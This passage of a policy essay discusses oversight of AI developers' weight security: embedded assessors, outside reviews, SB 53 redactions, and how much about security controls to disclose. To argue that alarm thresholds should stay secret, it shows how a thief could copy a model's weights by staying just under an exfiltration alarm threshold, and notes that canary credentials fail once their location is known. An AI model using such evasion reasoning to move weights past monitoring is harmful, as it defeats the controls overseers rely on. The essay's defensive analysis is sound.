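Embedded assessors have better access than ordinary auditors. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations mainly study how models behave and don't specialise in testing logins, so how much they learn about stolen credentials will depend on the scope they agreed. An embedded assessor might still notice staff sharing an account or approving requests without reading them, which a yearly audit could easily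 miss.

Anthropic's policy also provides for a yearly outside review of whether the company followed its own procedures, but the review does not cover whether those procedures made anything safer. A company could pass by publishing each report on time, even if the reports described weak controls.

### How much should developers disclose?

Anthropic says it has removed parts of its public roadmap to protect intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. The security argument is strongest for detection. Suppose an alarm sounds when an account sends more than 20 gigabytes a day out of the cluster. A thief who knows this can send 19 gigabytes a day and copy a 1-terabyte model in 53 days without setting it off. If he doesn't know the limit, he has to move very slowly or risk discovery. Likewise, a canary credential is useless against someone who knows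 where it is.

The argument is much weaker for controls that prevent access. A security key protects an account just as well when the attacker knows about it, because he still lacks the private key. Cryptographers have long designed systems to stay secure on the assumption that an enemy will learn how they work. A developer could therefore say which login methods it accepts, how many people can read the weights and how long their access lasts, while keeping its alarm thresholds and the names of those people secret. Disclosing that few people have access might encourage an attacker to look for them, but he would probably do that anyway.

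Disclosure could help customers and governments choose more secure developers, and help employees tell when their company is breaking its word. It could also help with the problem Anthropic gives as its reason for not promising SL4. Some of Anthropic's commitments apply when it is confident that competitors are taking similar precautions, and it says these commitments depend on developers offering "legible demonstrations" that they are doing so. If every company keeps its controls secret, none can be confident about the others' precautions, so each has an excuse to wait.

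SB 53 lets developers remove details from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. A regulator or court could later compare the developer's actions with that full version.

Outside organisations can also review a developer's risk reports privately. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and gives the full text to at least 200 employees. The August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), treats weight security as one way to block harmful actions by the company's own models. When an outside organisation reviews a report, it receives a nearly complete version and comments publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic.

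Anthropic has to arrange such a review if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. Otherwise, it has to do so only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions for themselves. Anthropic's leadership or the trust decides whether the report omits that much.
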